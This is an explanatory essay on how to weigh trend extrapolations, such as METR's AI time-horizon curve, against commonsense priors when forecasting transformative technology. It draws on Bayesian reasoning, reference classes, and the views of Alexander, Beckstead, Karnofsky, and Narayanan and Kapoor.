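# Commonsense priors against explicit arguments in forecasting transformative technology

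## How a forecast from trends and a forecast from common sense come into conflict

Forecasting transformative technology means estimating whether, and by when, some invention will change the economy or society about as much as farming or industrial machinery did. Forecasters rely on explicit arguments and on common sense. An explicit argument is usually a curve fitted to past progress and extended into the future. Common sense here means the expectation that societies change slowly, and that an argument for sudden upheaval probably leaves something out. The two often lead to very different forecasts, and writers in economics, philosophy and the psychology of judgement disagree about how much weight each deserves.

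METR, a nonprofit that evaluates artificial intelligence (AI) systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubles every four months. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will transform the economy within ten years. If they extend this trend for even a few years, they will predict machines that do long professional projects on their own, and therefore an economy unlike the present one.

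Most professional economic forecasters do not expect a large acceleration in growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The median respondent in each group expected US output to grow by about 2.5% a year around 2030, close to the recent average of 2.4%.

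### How large a change counts

In this report, a transformative technology is one that changes the economy or society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Steam-powered industry meets this definition, but the smartphone does not. The comparison to these revolutions comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which he wrote to guide grants by the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

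Readers tend to picture something smaller than Muehlhauser means by "transformative AI", so in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on his charts, including the Black Death, both world wars and the later waves of invention known as the second and third industrial revolutions. The threshold is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would consist of. Two forecasters who imagine the same future can therefore give different probabilities because they set the threshold in different places.

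### Reading the future off a curve

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future. If performance doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of four months, performance grows 8-fold in one year, 64-fold in two, and more than a billion-fold in ten.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, gives a more modest example. At the start of 2026, the best model on METR's software tasks succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a human engineer five hours. This time horizon had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The researcher had made their own forecasts only a month earlier and already thought them much too conservative.

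Nobody should take the billion-fold increase literally, since it would extend five-hour tasks to more than two million working years. The argument for transformation requires only a 400-fold increase, from five hours to a working year of 2,000 hours. That is between eight and nine doublings, which would take just under three years at four months each, or about five years at seven months each. The extrapolator assumes that the same growth will continue for another three to five years, and that tasks of that length matter to the economy as much as the argument supposes.

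It is unclear whether the doubling time is closer to four months or seven. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the original data showed a doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that release, METR had noted from the start that the pace might have quickened in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but only six data points supported the faster figure. METR also acknowledges that the trend shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks, and it had timed humans on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

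Extrapolation can also predict slow progress, depending on which trend the forecaster extends. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that in 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. Hanson extrapolated from their answers and estimated that reaching that level would take a century or more.

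### Common sense as a starting probability

A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before weighing a given argument or piece of evidence. A commonsense prior is based on what sensible, informed people expect without following any specific argument. Someone who has never studied AI but knows that rich economies have grown by two or three per cent a year for decades will expect about the same growth over the next ten years.

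*Common sense as a prior*, the fullest statement of the idea, recommends believing what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had your evidence and were trying to be accurate. Trustworthiness has to rest on indicators that many people would accept, such as success in a field that rewards good predictions, because the people who impress us personally tend to share our blind spots. The coalition's opinion is a starting point that evidence can change. The essay also requires people to *update* in ways the coalition would approve of, which is harder because nobody can write down how such a group would respond to every possible argument.

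Much of the commonsense prior about technology comes from a belief in social inertia, the tendency of institutions, habits and capital stock to change slowly even when technology changes fast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, summarises examples the surveyed economists gave when explaining their growth forecasts. Electrification, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity rose. Power plants and data centres take years to build, and firms take time to fit new tools into their work. Some respondents added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

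The respondents' 2.5% is not strictly a prior, though. They took an average of eight hours to complete a survey about AI, so the figure already includes whatever weight they gave to the arguments for rapid change.

### Putting the two together

Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far evidence should move a prior. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5% means one chance in favour for every nineteen against, so the odds are 1 to 19. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

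posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 5% prior that some technology will transform the economy within ten years, then learns that its performance doubles every four months. Suppose too that growth this fast occurs in 40% of technologies that go on to transform the economy and 10% of those that don't. (Both figures are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 10, or 4. The 5% prior is equivalent to odds of 1 to 19, which become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%.

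A forecaster who starts at 5% and sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise the claim's probability to about 17%, so the claim is still probably false. Reaching 50% from the same prior would take a likelihood ratio of 19. With a ratio of 4, a forecaster who started at 30% would end at 63%, and one who started at 0.1% would end at 0.4%.

People who disagree about the final probability may disagree about the prior, the likelihood ratio or both, and it helps to find out which. A sceptic can accept every data point on the curve and still think the likelihood ratio is near 1, since a convincing argument can be weak evidence if people also make convincing arguments for false conclusions.

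### Inside and outside views

Psychologists describe a related disagreement as one between an inside view and an outside view. An inside view is a forecast based on the causal details of the case at hand. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, and those cases are called the reference class.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman illustrates this with a textbook on judgement and decision making that he and a team began writing for Israeli schools in the 1970s. After a year of good progress, he asked everyone to estimate privately how long the draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The expert had already known this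 when writing down an estimate similar to everyone else's. The book took eight years. Kahneman calls such a close match a fluke and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, his 1993 paper with Dan Lovallo, traces over-optimistic forecasts in general to the habit of treating each problem as unique.

A forecast from trends can be an inside view or an outside view, so these terms don't reliably distinguish it from a forecast from common sense. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, lists the ways people use each term, and extrapolation appears on both lists. Continuing a long data series while ignoring its causes looks like an outside view, but arguing that computing power drives AI progress, and that its curve is therefore the one to extend, looks like an inside view.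 Kokotajlo also complains that people now say "outside view" when they mean that an idea sounds like science fiction, which gives a hunch the good reputation of reference classes.

A forecaster who uses a reference class still has to choose it. LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on a forum about reasoning and AI, records a dispute between Hanson, who wants forecasts to start from a class of similar cases, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answers that each side will pick the class that suits it. A forecast of the internet, for example, could have started from television or from the invention of agriculture. Yudkowsky also points out that the experiments supporting the method involved very similar cases, such as this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. Transformative technologies have no such close precedents, which seems a good reason to trust the method less here than for textbooks,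 though not to abandon it.

### Three things that "intuition" can mean

When someone hears the argument from a four-month doubling time and says it just feels wrong, the feeling could be any of three things.

A commonsense forecast could rest on a base rate absorbed from experience. A person who has watched many confident technology launches achieve little has learned roughly how often that happens, without counting. Center on Long-Term Risk describes intuition as often unconscious, fuzzy pattern-matching, which arguably makes it a rough kind of reference-class forecasting. Such knowledge can be sound even when the person who has it explains it badly. *Common sense as a prior* describes villagers in Java who treated night blindness by dropping the juice of roasted lamb's liver into a child's eyes. They then fed the child the rest of the liver, which they did not consider part of the treatment.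 The vitamin A in the liver was what helped.

The feeling could instead be a suspicion that the argument has a hidden flaw. *The Common Sense of Bayesianism*, an essay on the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, argues that if A implies B, and B is absurd, a person can either accept B or reject A, and should ask which is more likely to be right. The essay applies this to a study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who found that a higher minimum wage did not reduce employment. Its author thought it more likely that the statistical methods were unreliable than that employers ignore the price of labour, and so became only slightly less confident that raising the minimum wage reduces employment. A sceptic can reason the same way about a forecast of explosive growth without being able to say which premise is false.

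A forecast could also seem absurd because people fail to imagine change. Erdil reproduces a 2016 table in which the computer scientist Andrew Ng set out what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most striking by 2025. Someone in 2016 who found it absurd that a machine might write software could simply have been unable to imagine it.

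Disbelief in a forecast is evidence against it when it comes from an absorbed base rate or a suspected flaw in the argument, because both tend to be stronger when the forecast is wrong. But a person who disbelieves the forecast only because they cannot picture a changed world would feel the same disbelief whether or not the change was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the disbelief should not change the odds.

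The three are hard to tell apart, and people are quick to assume the worst of their opponents. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates of AI to "exponential blindness". Its example is a University of Pennsylvania preprint which argued that METR's curve was about to flatten. The preprint appeared on the day two companies released models that, according to the essay, continued the trend. The preprint may well have been wrong, but it argued that the curve is S-shaped, and making that argument requires a clear understanding of exponential growth.

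### What a technology can do, and what it has changed

The question about the four-month doubling combines two forecasts: what the technology will be able to do in ten years, and how much it will have changed society by then. A performance curve is direct evidence about capability, while social inertia matters mostly for the effects on society.

Karnofsky gives two definitions of transformative AI, one based on effects and the other mostly on abilities. The rough definition is AI that brings about a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The detailed one includes, for instance, AI that can do the work behind more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at a similar cost to employing people. He thinks AI that met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, but says that neither strictly implies the other. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* defines the term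 by effects on the world and uses names such as "artificial general intelligence" for capabilities.

Karger and colleagues designed their survey to separate AI's capabilities from its adoption. They asked respondents for economic forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030, and told them that the scenarios did not cover adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an expert five days. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance and the moderate scenario 47%. The typical economist therefore thought large advances were more likely than not, but still forecast ordinary growth.

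Assuming the rapid scenario raised growth forecasts less than an extrapolator would expect. The median economist's forecast for the late 2040s rose to 3.5%, and the median AI expert's to 5.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute calculates that 3.5% growth would make the US economy of 2050 about a quarter larger than 2.5% growth would. The difference is large, but the United States had a decade of 3.5% growth in the 1990s. The 69 economists in the final sample were younger and more often European than the population they were drawn from, although reweighting for experience and region barely changed the results. On long-run outcomes, the experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. Karger and colleagues present this as a correction to Cunningham, who had attributed the disagreement to different views about the pace of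 AI progress.

AI capability varies more across tasks than a single curve suggests. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, even as scores on checkable tasks kept rising. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI handles much shorter tasks in those companies' real research than benchmark trends predict. If he is right, part of the slowness that people attribute to society comes from the technology itself.

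Neither forecast captures the date when transformation becomes locked in. Muehlhauser explains that when his organisation spoke of a decent chance of transformation within a couple of decades, it meant that the effects might be more or less locked in by then, not necessarily that they would have arrived. Growth could still be 2.5% in the year that happened. This prediction is coherent but hard to check, because an economy in which the change is locked in could look much the same for years as one in which it never comes.

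## The case for discounting arguments that seem sound

Someone can follow the argument from a four-month doubling, find no mistake in it, and still barely change their forecast. Several writers defend this as the right response to some arguments.

### How much a convincing argument proves

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, came to this view by reading bad history books. In Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, he recalls finding *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history, obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as obviously correct, until the replies to them won him back. After several more rounds, he turned to similar authors. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory, but the theories could not all be true, since they variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's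 orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or a meteor strike. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for declining to weigh arguments in a field where one's own judgement has proved useless. He defends it as correct Bayesian reasoning. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, then how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence that it is true, and the listener should keep their prior.

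The table applies this to a claim with a 5% prior. In each row, the listener has heard an argument for the claim and found it convincing.

| Chance the argument would convince if the claim is true | Chance it would convince if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 9 | about 32% |

All three listeners feel equally convinced, but they should assign different probabilities to the conclusion because false arguments fool them at different rates. Nobody can find out their own rate by examining how sure they feel. To get from 5% to even odds, a listener would have to fall for fewer than one in twenty false arguments.

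The chance that a reader will be convinced of a false claim also depends on how many people argue for it. If a false claim has ten able advocates, each with an independent 20% chance of convincing a reader, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Forecasts of upheaval attract many able advocates, so a person who reads widely will probably meet a convincing case for one whether or not it is true. The same person will probably also meet a convincing case that little will change.

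Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people should use it more widely, because a clever salesman or politician could otherwise talk them into anything. Even the cleverest people he knows seem to follow it at times. None has given him a coherent refutation of the argument that we live in a computer simulation, but they don't live as if it were true.

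The rule covers forecasts of transformative technology if the subject is more like ancient history than like the subjects on which Alexander trusts himself. Forecasters could take his test by reading confident forecasts that contradict one another and counting how many seem right. A forecaster who finds that most of them do belongs near the top row of the table.

Someone who follows the rule and keeps a 5% prior on an economic upheaval still has enough reason to make some preparation for it. Alexander says, half in jest, that he will agree a bronze-age theory makes complete sense and then refuse to admit the slightest possibility that it is right. This raises the worry that the rule makes a belief immune to evidence, but his own reasoning doesn't support such a refusal.

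The rule discounts persuasiveness but not every kind of evidence. Alexander's example is a doctor who ignores exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until repeated trials and reviews have filtered them. Such doctors still change their minds, though slowly. In technology forecasting, the nearest equivalent to those trials and reviews is a dated prediction. If an extrapolator predicts a level of performance and machines reach it on time, the sceptic has evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive the argument was. That evidence supports the performance curve more than the claim that the economy will follow.

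In the second row of the table, the listener had a 61.5% chance of finding the argument convincing, which would raise their estimate from 5% to 7.3%, and a 38.5% chance of finding it unconvincing, which would lower it to 1.3%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, must equal the original 5%. So a sceptic who refuses to raise their estimate after hearing a good argument for transformation can't consistently lower it after hearing a bad one.

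A writer on Econlib, an economics site, proposed a bet that tests for this. Hanson would choose what the writer read, and the writer would report honestly how it changed his confidence in his own position. If his confidence fell, he would pay Hanson for the time spent compiling the list. If it rose, Hanson would pay him for the time spent reading. The writer thought that, as a good Bayesian, he would lose half the time, whereas someone certain of winning would not be weighing what he read. Strictly, a Bayesian's expected rises and falls must balance in total size rather than in number, because many small rises can offset one large fall, but the writer also offered to scale the stakes to the size of the change.

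A harder objection is that people who followed the rule would have rejected every true novelty that sounded strange at first. Alexander largely accepts this. He thinks people who never learn helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but also that only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. He is glad that both sorts of people exist. This division of labour seems broadly right to me for a society, but it doesn't tell an individual forecaster which sort to be.

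### Whose judgement to borrow

Alexander could defer to archaeologists on ancient history, but transformative technology has no comparable settled profession. Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* addresses this situation. It uses the term "elite common sense" for the combined reasoning standards of a coalition of trustworthy people.

He suggests the top tenth of people with an Ivy League-standard education as a rough guide to the coalition's membership. If he consulted only the twenty cleverest people he had met, he would know their opinions but would probably share their blind spots. A panel of leading academics, business people and a hundred heads of state would be broader, but he would have little idea what its members thought. Elite common sense usually defers to recognised experts where they exist, fully in physics but only partly in economics.

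Beckstead gives more weight to what such people conclude than to the reasons they offer. People can pick up a successful practice without knowing why it works. Beckstead was raised to pray at bedtime by giving thanks, going over the day's mistakes and asking for things, and he now thinks these habits help for reasons that have nothing to do with God. A stated reason may also be only one of many weak considerations behind a belief, so refuting it does little to weaken the belief. An economist who says that electrification took decades to raise productivity might lose an argument about electrification and still be right to expect slow growth.

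Some successful people work differently. Beckstead quotes Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, who says he never cared much about other people's conclusions, only about their reasoning. Beckstead suspects that reasoning matters more when the people involved are as formidable as Dalio and his critics.

Trusting conclusions over the arguments for them makes most sense where experience has eliminated the bad conclusions. The Javanese liver treatment survived for centuries because children who received it got better. Nobody has lived through enough industrial revolutions to learn from mistakes how to predict the next one. Beckstead expects people to aim for accuracy when errors harm them now, but not necessarily when the rewards for accuracy are far off. By his own standard, elite common sense should be less reliable about the economy in thirty years than about running a business.

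Beckstead replies to the objection that common sense has often been wrong by asking whether the alternative is more reliable. If the 2008 financial crisis showed that traders price derivatives badly, an amateur would still have no reason to trust their own prices unless they had grounds for thinking themselves less prone to the same mistake. This is a good reply to someone relying on a hunch, but it is less effective against a forecaster with a record of better predictions, which is the kind of evidence Beckstead agrees should count.

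In a comment on Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay, a law student described researching the history of eugenics and finding convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation almost everywhere, including in the US Supreme Court, which upheld it in *Buck v. Bell* with a single dissent. The example supports Alexander's warning about clever arguments, but it is awkward for Beckstead's position because these arguments persuaded the educated elite.

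Beckstead suggests testing an unconventional view by trying to convince a broad coalition of impressive people, though merely beating them in an argument doesn't count. He imagines the world's cleverest creationist debating an ordinary schoolchild who believes in evolution. The child would lose badly but should hardly change their mind, because they know that somebody could beat them whichever side they took. But if most of a broad and initially doubtful group came to accept a view after careful discussion, that would be good evidence that the view met their standards. A forecaster who relies on extrapolation could apply the test by taking their argument to economists, engineers and officials with no stake in the result.

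The test assumes that sensible people would hear about the relevant evidence. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, offers the counterexample of BD+, a copy-protection system for Blu-ray discs. An analyst had said BD+ would take ten years to crack, but commercial software could copy the discs one month after they appeared. Dai believes most cryptographers privately thought such systems were hopeless but had no reason to tell executives. He recommends asking whether one would hear the same reassurance even if the system were weak.

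Dai's question is Alexander's rule applied to common sense. If sensible people who had not studied a technology would expect ordinary growth whether or not a transformation was coming, their expectation is only weak evidence against a transformation. Beckstead replies that the executives lacked expert opinion, which is different from lacking elite common sense, and that a method can give the best available answer and still be wrong. His reply seems fair, but it means a forecaster has to ask how much the coalition knows before deferring to it.

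He admits that his framework is weakest when people won't consider the arguments carefully, as with religion and politics, and when a bet against conventional wisdom has a large upside, little downside and a result within a tolerable time, as with many start-ups and scientific hypotheses. He would allow a few bets of the second kind even if the coalition rejects them. This exception is part of his answer about true novelties. He also argues that successful people may look unconventional for the same reason that the richest gamblers took the biggest risks, but the gamblers who lost the most took them too. Long-range forecasts don't fit the exception well, because the result may take decades.

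### One long argument or many short ones

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, written for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped found, Holden Karnofsky contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking breaks a question into parts, takes the best guess on each, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking considers what each of several separate perspectives implies and gives less weight to the uncertain ones.

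His example of sequence thinking is Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that a future society will revive them. Hanson listed ten conditions, including that civilisation survives, that someone is willing to pay for the revival, and that freezing preserves enough detail of the brain. He gave nine of them an 80% chance and one, a workable scientific model of brain cells, 50%. Their product is a 6.7% chance of success, which might be worth the high price because the revived person could live for a very long time.

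Karnofsky points out that if one of the 80% steps deserves a far lower figure, such as one in 100,000, the total falls from 6.7% to less than one in a million. If the argument has missed an eleventh step with a 10% chance, the total falls to 0.7%. Errors in the other direction can't compensate, because raising an 80% step to certainty lifts the total only to 8.4%.

People do disagree this much about single steps. In the comments on Hanson's post at his blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader accepted all ten conditions but gave the model of brain cells a 0.1% chance and lowered several others. The reader put the result at about one in a billion, but the figures multiply to about one in seven million. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, six people assessed a similar chain, and their estimates of the overall chance of success ranged from 65% to about one in 1,500. Their estimates of the chance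 that current freezing methods fail to preserve everything necessary ranged from 0% to 95%. That step alone accounts for a factor of 20 between the most and least hopeful of the six.

The disputed step may be philosophical rather than technical. In another Econlib post, the writer who proposed the bet says Hanson would be right if cryonics offered him a 5% chance of ten more healthy years. If it offered a 5% chance of a computer simulation of him and a one-in-a-million chance of reviving Hanson himself, the writer thinks it would be an undue burden on his family. The two sides could agree on every fact about brains and computers and still differ by a factor of 50,000 on Hanson's chance of survival, because they disagree about whether the simulation would be him.

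Long chains can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Cryonics Chances*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson polled his readers on the probability of each of eight steps and, separately, on the total probability. Multiplying the typical answers for the steps gave about a sixtieth of the typical total. Either the readers were too pessimistic about the steps or too optimistic about the total, and the polls can't show which. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look impossible by dividing it into enough conditions, particularly if it could happen in several ways and the chain describes only one.

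The argument that extrapolates a performance curve to transformation has fewer steps than Hanson's. It requires performance to keep growing for a few years, the measured tasks to resemble valuable work, and firms to adopt the machines widely. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 51% if each step is 80% likely and 12.5% if each is 50% likely. A shorter argument has fewer places for a hidden error, but someone who gives wide adoption within ten years a 2% chance can accept the other two steps and still not expect transformation in that time.

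### Keeping uncertain models in their place

Karnofsky doubts that it is enough for sequence thinkers to mark down estimates they know are shaky. He imagines comparing a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker cuts the second charity's estimated benefit by 95% because the calculation is speculative, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer the first charity, and by another 95% because charities like the first have a better record. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the second charity still comes out ahead if the original figure counted enough future people.

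Cluster thinking prevents this by limiting how far an uncertain perspective can affect the decision, which Karnofsky calls sandboxing. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another therefore gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times better. An argument's weight depends on its robustness, by which he means roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive more information and thought.

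Karnofsky adds a principle he calls regression to normality: the stranger an argument's implications, the more robust it must be before anyone acts on it. To show why, he imagines a drunk person who has found a clever reason to jump from a height. The drunk person could try to correct for being drunk, but would do so with the same impaired judgement, so a firm rule against unusual and drastic actions works better. Karnofsky accepts that the comparison weakens as a person's judgement improves relative to other people's, but warns that this is easy to overestimate.

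The examples concern what to do, and Karnofsky says explicitly that he is defending better decisions and not more accurate beliefs. A cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without settling how likely space colonisation is. A forecaster has to produce a probability, so the method needs some adaptation. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, sketches a formal version that helps. Each model gives an estimate *e* with an uncertainty *u*, measured as a standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the combined estimate is

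(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

Suppose, using invented figures, that past growth implies a forecast of 2.5% a year, give or take one percentage point, while a trend argument implies 20%, give or take ten. The combined estimate is 2.7%. If the trend forecast were 40% with the same uncertainty, the combined estimate would rise only to 2.9%. But if the argument's supporters kept the forecast at 20% and reduced its uncertainty from ten points to two, the combined estimate would rise to 6%. They would therefore raise the estimate much more by checking their assumptions to reduce the uncertainty than by predicting even faster growth.

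The formula has a serious weakness for this purpose. In a comment on the GiveWell post, Beckstead considers one model that predicts 1,000, give or take 10, and another that predicts 10,000, give or take 100. The formula returns about 1,089, which is practically impossible under either model. He asks why Karnofsky doesn't instead give each model a probability of being right. The same problem arises with forecasts of transformation. People disagree about whether an economy growing at 2.5% will start growing at 20%, and hardly anyone on either side expects 2.7%. Giving each possibility a probability describes that disagreement better than averaging them does.

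A forecaster who sandboxes an uncertain argument stays close to whatever their other perspectives imply, which is different from calling the argument's conclusion improbable. If those perspectives give a transformation a 20% chance, a weak argument for it is no reason to go lower. Karnofsky rejects both lowering a probability merely because it is uncertain and raising it to avoid overconfidence.

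Robert Wiblin, another commenter, conjectures that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but fails where the stakes are highest. He imagines a charity promoting space colonisation that gets full marks for scale when people believe the solar system is all there is. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger, but under cluster thinking the charity's ranking doesn't change, because it already had full marks. Karnofsky disagrees with Wiblin, and thinks a well-informed person might reasonably ignore the discovery. For a forecaster, large stakes are a reason to prepare for an unlikely transformation, but they don't make it more likely.

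Cluster thinking can also protect a belief from criticism. When someone refutes one reason for expecting slow change, the cluster thinker can reply that nine others remain. Helen Toner asks how to tell cluster thinking from rationalisation, and Karnofsky admits that he often mistakes one for the other. Beckstead suggests re-examining the remaining reasons whenever one is badly weakened. Karnofsky advises people trying to persuade a cluster thinker to look for independent support, because an argument without visible flaws may still be fragile. He took the case for helping the poor overseas more seriously after learning, among other things, that people he respected agreed with it and that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox.

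Karnofsky would explore with sequence thinking and make the final choice with cluster thinking. He considers sequence thinking better for generating new ideas, for open discussion and for understanding a subject deeply, and he thinks the world has too little of it. At first he dismissed several ideas as naive chains of logic, including the gains from letting workers move between countries and the warnings about global catastrophes. He had underestimated how much work had gone into their assumptions, and later judged the ideas extremely important. He went on to argue that this century may be the most important in history, so combining the two methods evidently did not stop him from reaching strange conclusions.

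The ideas Karnofsky wrongly dismissed weaken the case for discounting, because an early argument for a real transformation would probably look like them. It would be an unfamiliar chain of logic that had not yet been well tested. A cluster thinker would give it little weight at first, and would be right about most such arguments. This policy is reasonable only if somebody then tests the arguments and the forecaster reconsiders them when the results come in.

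### From Moore's hands to the economy of the future

Discounting such arguments has older roots in the philosophy of Thomas Reid. In effect, Reid held that priors should come from common sense, as *The Common Sense of Bayesianism* explains. In the twentieth century, the philosopher G. E. Moore used Reid's kind of reply against sceptics. He was surer that he had hands than of any philosophical premise implying that he couldn't know it, so he rejected the premise.

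Moore can reject the premise without finding the flaw in it, as an example with probabilities shows. Imagined numerically, a person might give a philosophical premise a 90% chance of being true and the claim that they have no hands a 0.1% chance, and treat the two as independent. An argument then proves that the premise implies the claim. This rules out the case in which the premise is true and they have hands, so they remove that case and rescale the remaining probabilities. The premise falls from 90% to under 1%, while the chance that they have no hands rises only to about 1%.

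The strength of the Moorean reply depends on the initial confidence that the conclusion is false. Suppose the premise is a set of assumptions about technology with a 50% chance of being true, and the conclusion is a transformation within ten years with a 5% chance. The same calculation lowers the probability of the assumptions to about 5% and raises that of the transformation to about 10%, which still favours the sceptic. If the transformation started at 30%, however, its probability would rise to 46%, and that of the assumptions would fall only to 23%.

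That confidence is harder to justify for the future, because nobody can observe the economy ten years from now the way Moore could see his hands. The belief that the economy will resemble today's is an inference from past growth, and an argument for transformation is partly an argument that past growth has become a poor guide. The sceptic therefore can't simply treat the belief as fixed and use it to reject that argument.

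Common sense also gives some support to the other side. *The Common Sense of Bayesianism* responds to the objection that common sense has often been wrong by noting that only a stronger common-sense belief can overturn another. People gave up the belief that the sun circles the Earth, for example, because they trusted other observations more. The assumption that steady progress usually continues for at least a few more years is as ordinary as the assumption that societies change slowly. A forecaster who follows Reid still has to decide which assumption is stronger in the case at hand.

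The reply applies best to short periods. A person might reasonably be 99% sure that no transformation will begin next year, and reject a clever argument to the contrary almost as firmly as Moore would. But a 1% chance every year compounds to a 26% chance over thirty years. Starting from 26%, the same argument with a 50% premise would raise the probability of transformation to about 41%.

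## The case that society changes more slowly than technology

Many people believe that societies change slowly but can't say what slows them down. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an explanation in the case of AI. They predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves quickly.

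"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so it is not predicting that AI will matter little. The paper also argues that people can keep advanced AI under control, but says a reader can accept the economic argument without accepting that one.

### Four stages between a method and its effects

When people say that AI is advancing quickly, they may mean several things. Narayanan and Kapoor use "invention" for new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots, and "innovation" for products that use those methods. Individuals and firms then have to adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms have to adapt to them. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, gives an example of each stage, a way to measure it and the limits on its speed.

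| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps professionals | Products have to be reliable as well as capable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn; mistakes can be dangerous |
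| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The argument depends least on the first row, since its authors think it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They doubt, though, that more research brings proportionally more progress. The number of machine learning papers doubles in under two years, but Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more. AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades.

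Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero took a few hours to become better at chess than any human, because it learned by playing against itself and losing did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive on harder roads, where they collected better data. That took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe.

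A product can also pass its tests and fail in use. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was a strong predictor in old records but came too late to be useful on the ward.

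Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that benchmarks show how much AI will change a profession. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, which mostly tests the recall and application of legal knowledge. Automating tasks such as preparing legal filings would change the profession most, but these tasks are the hardest to score because they have no single right answer.

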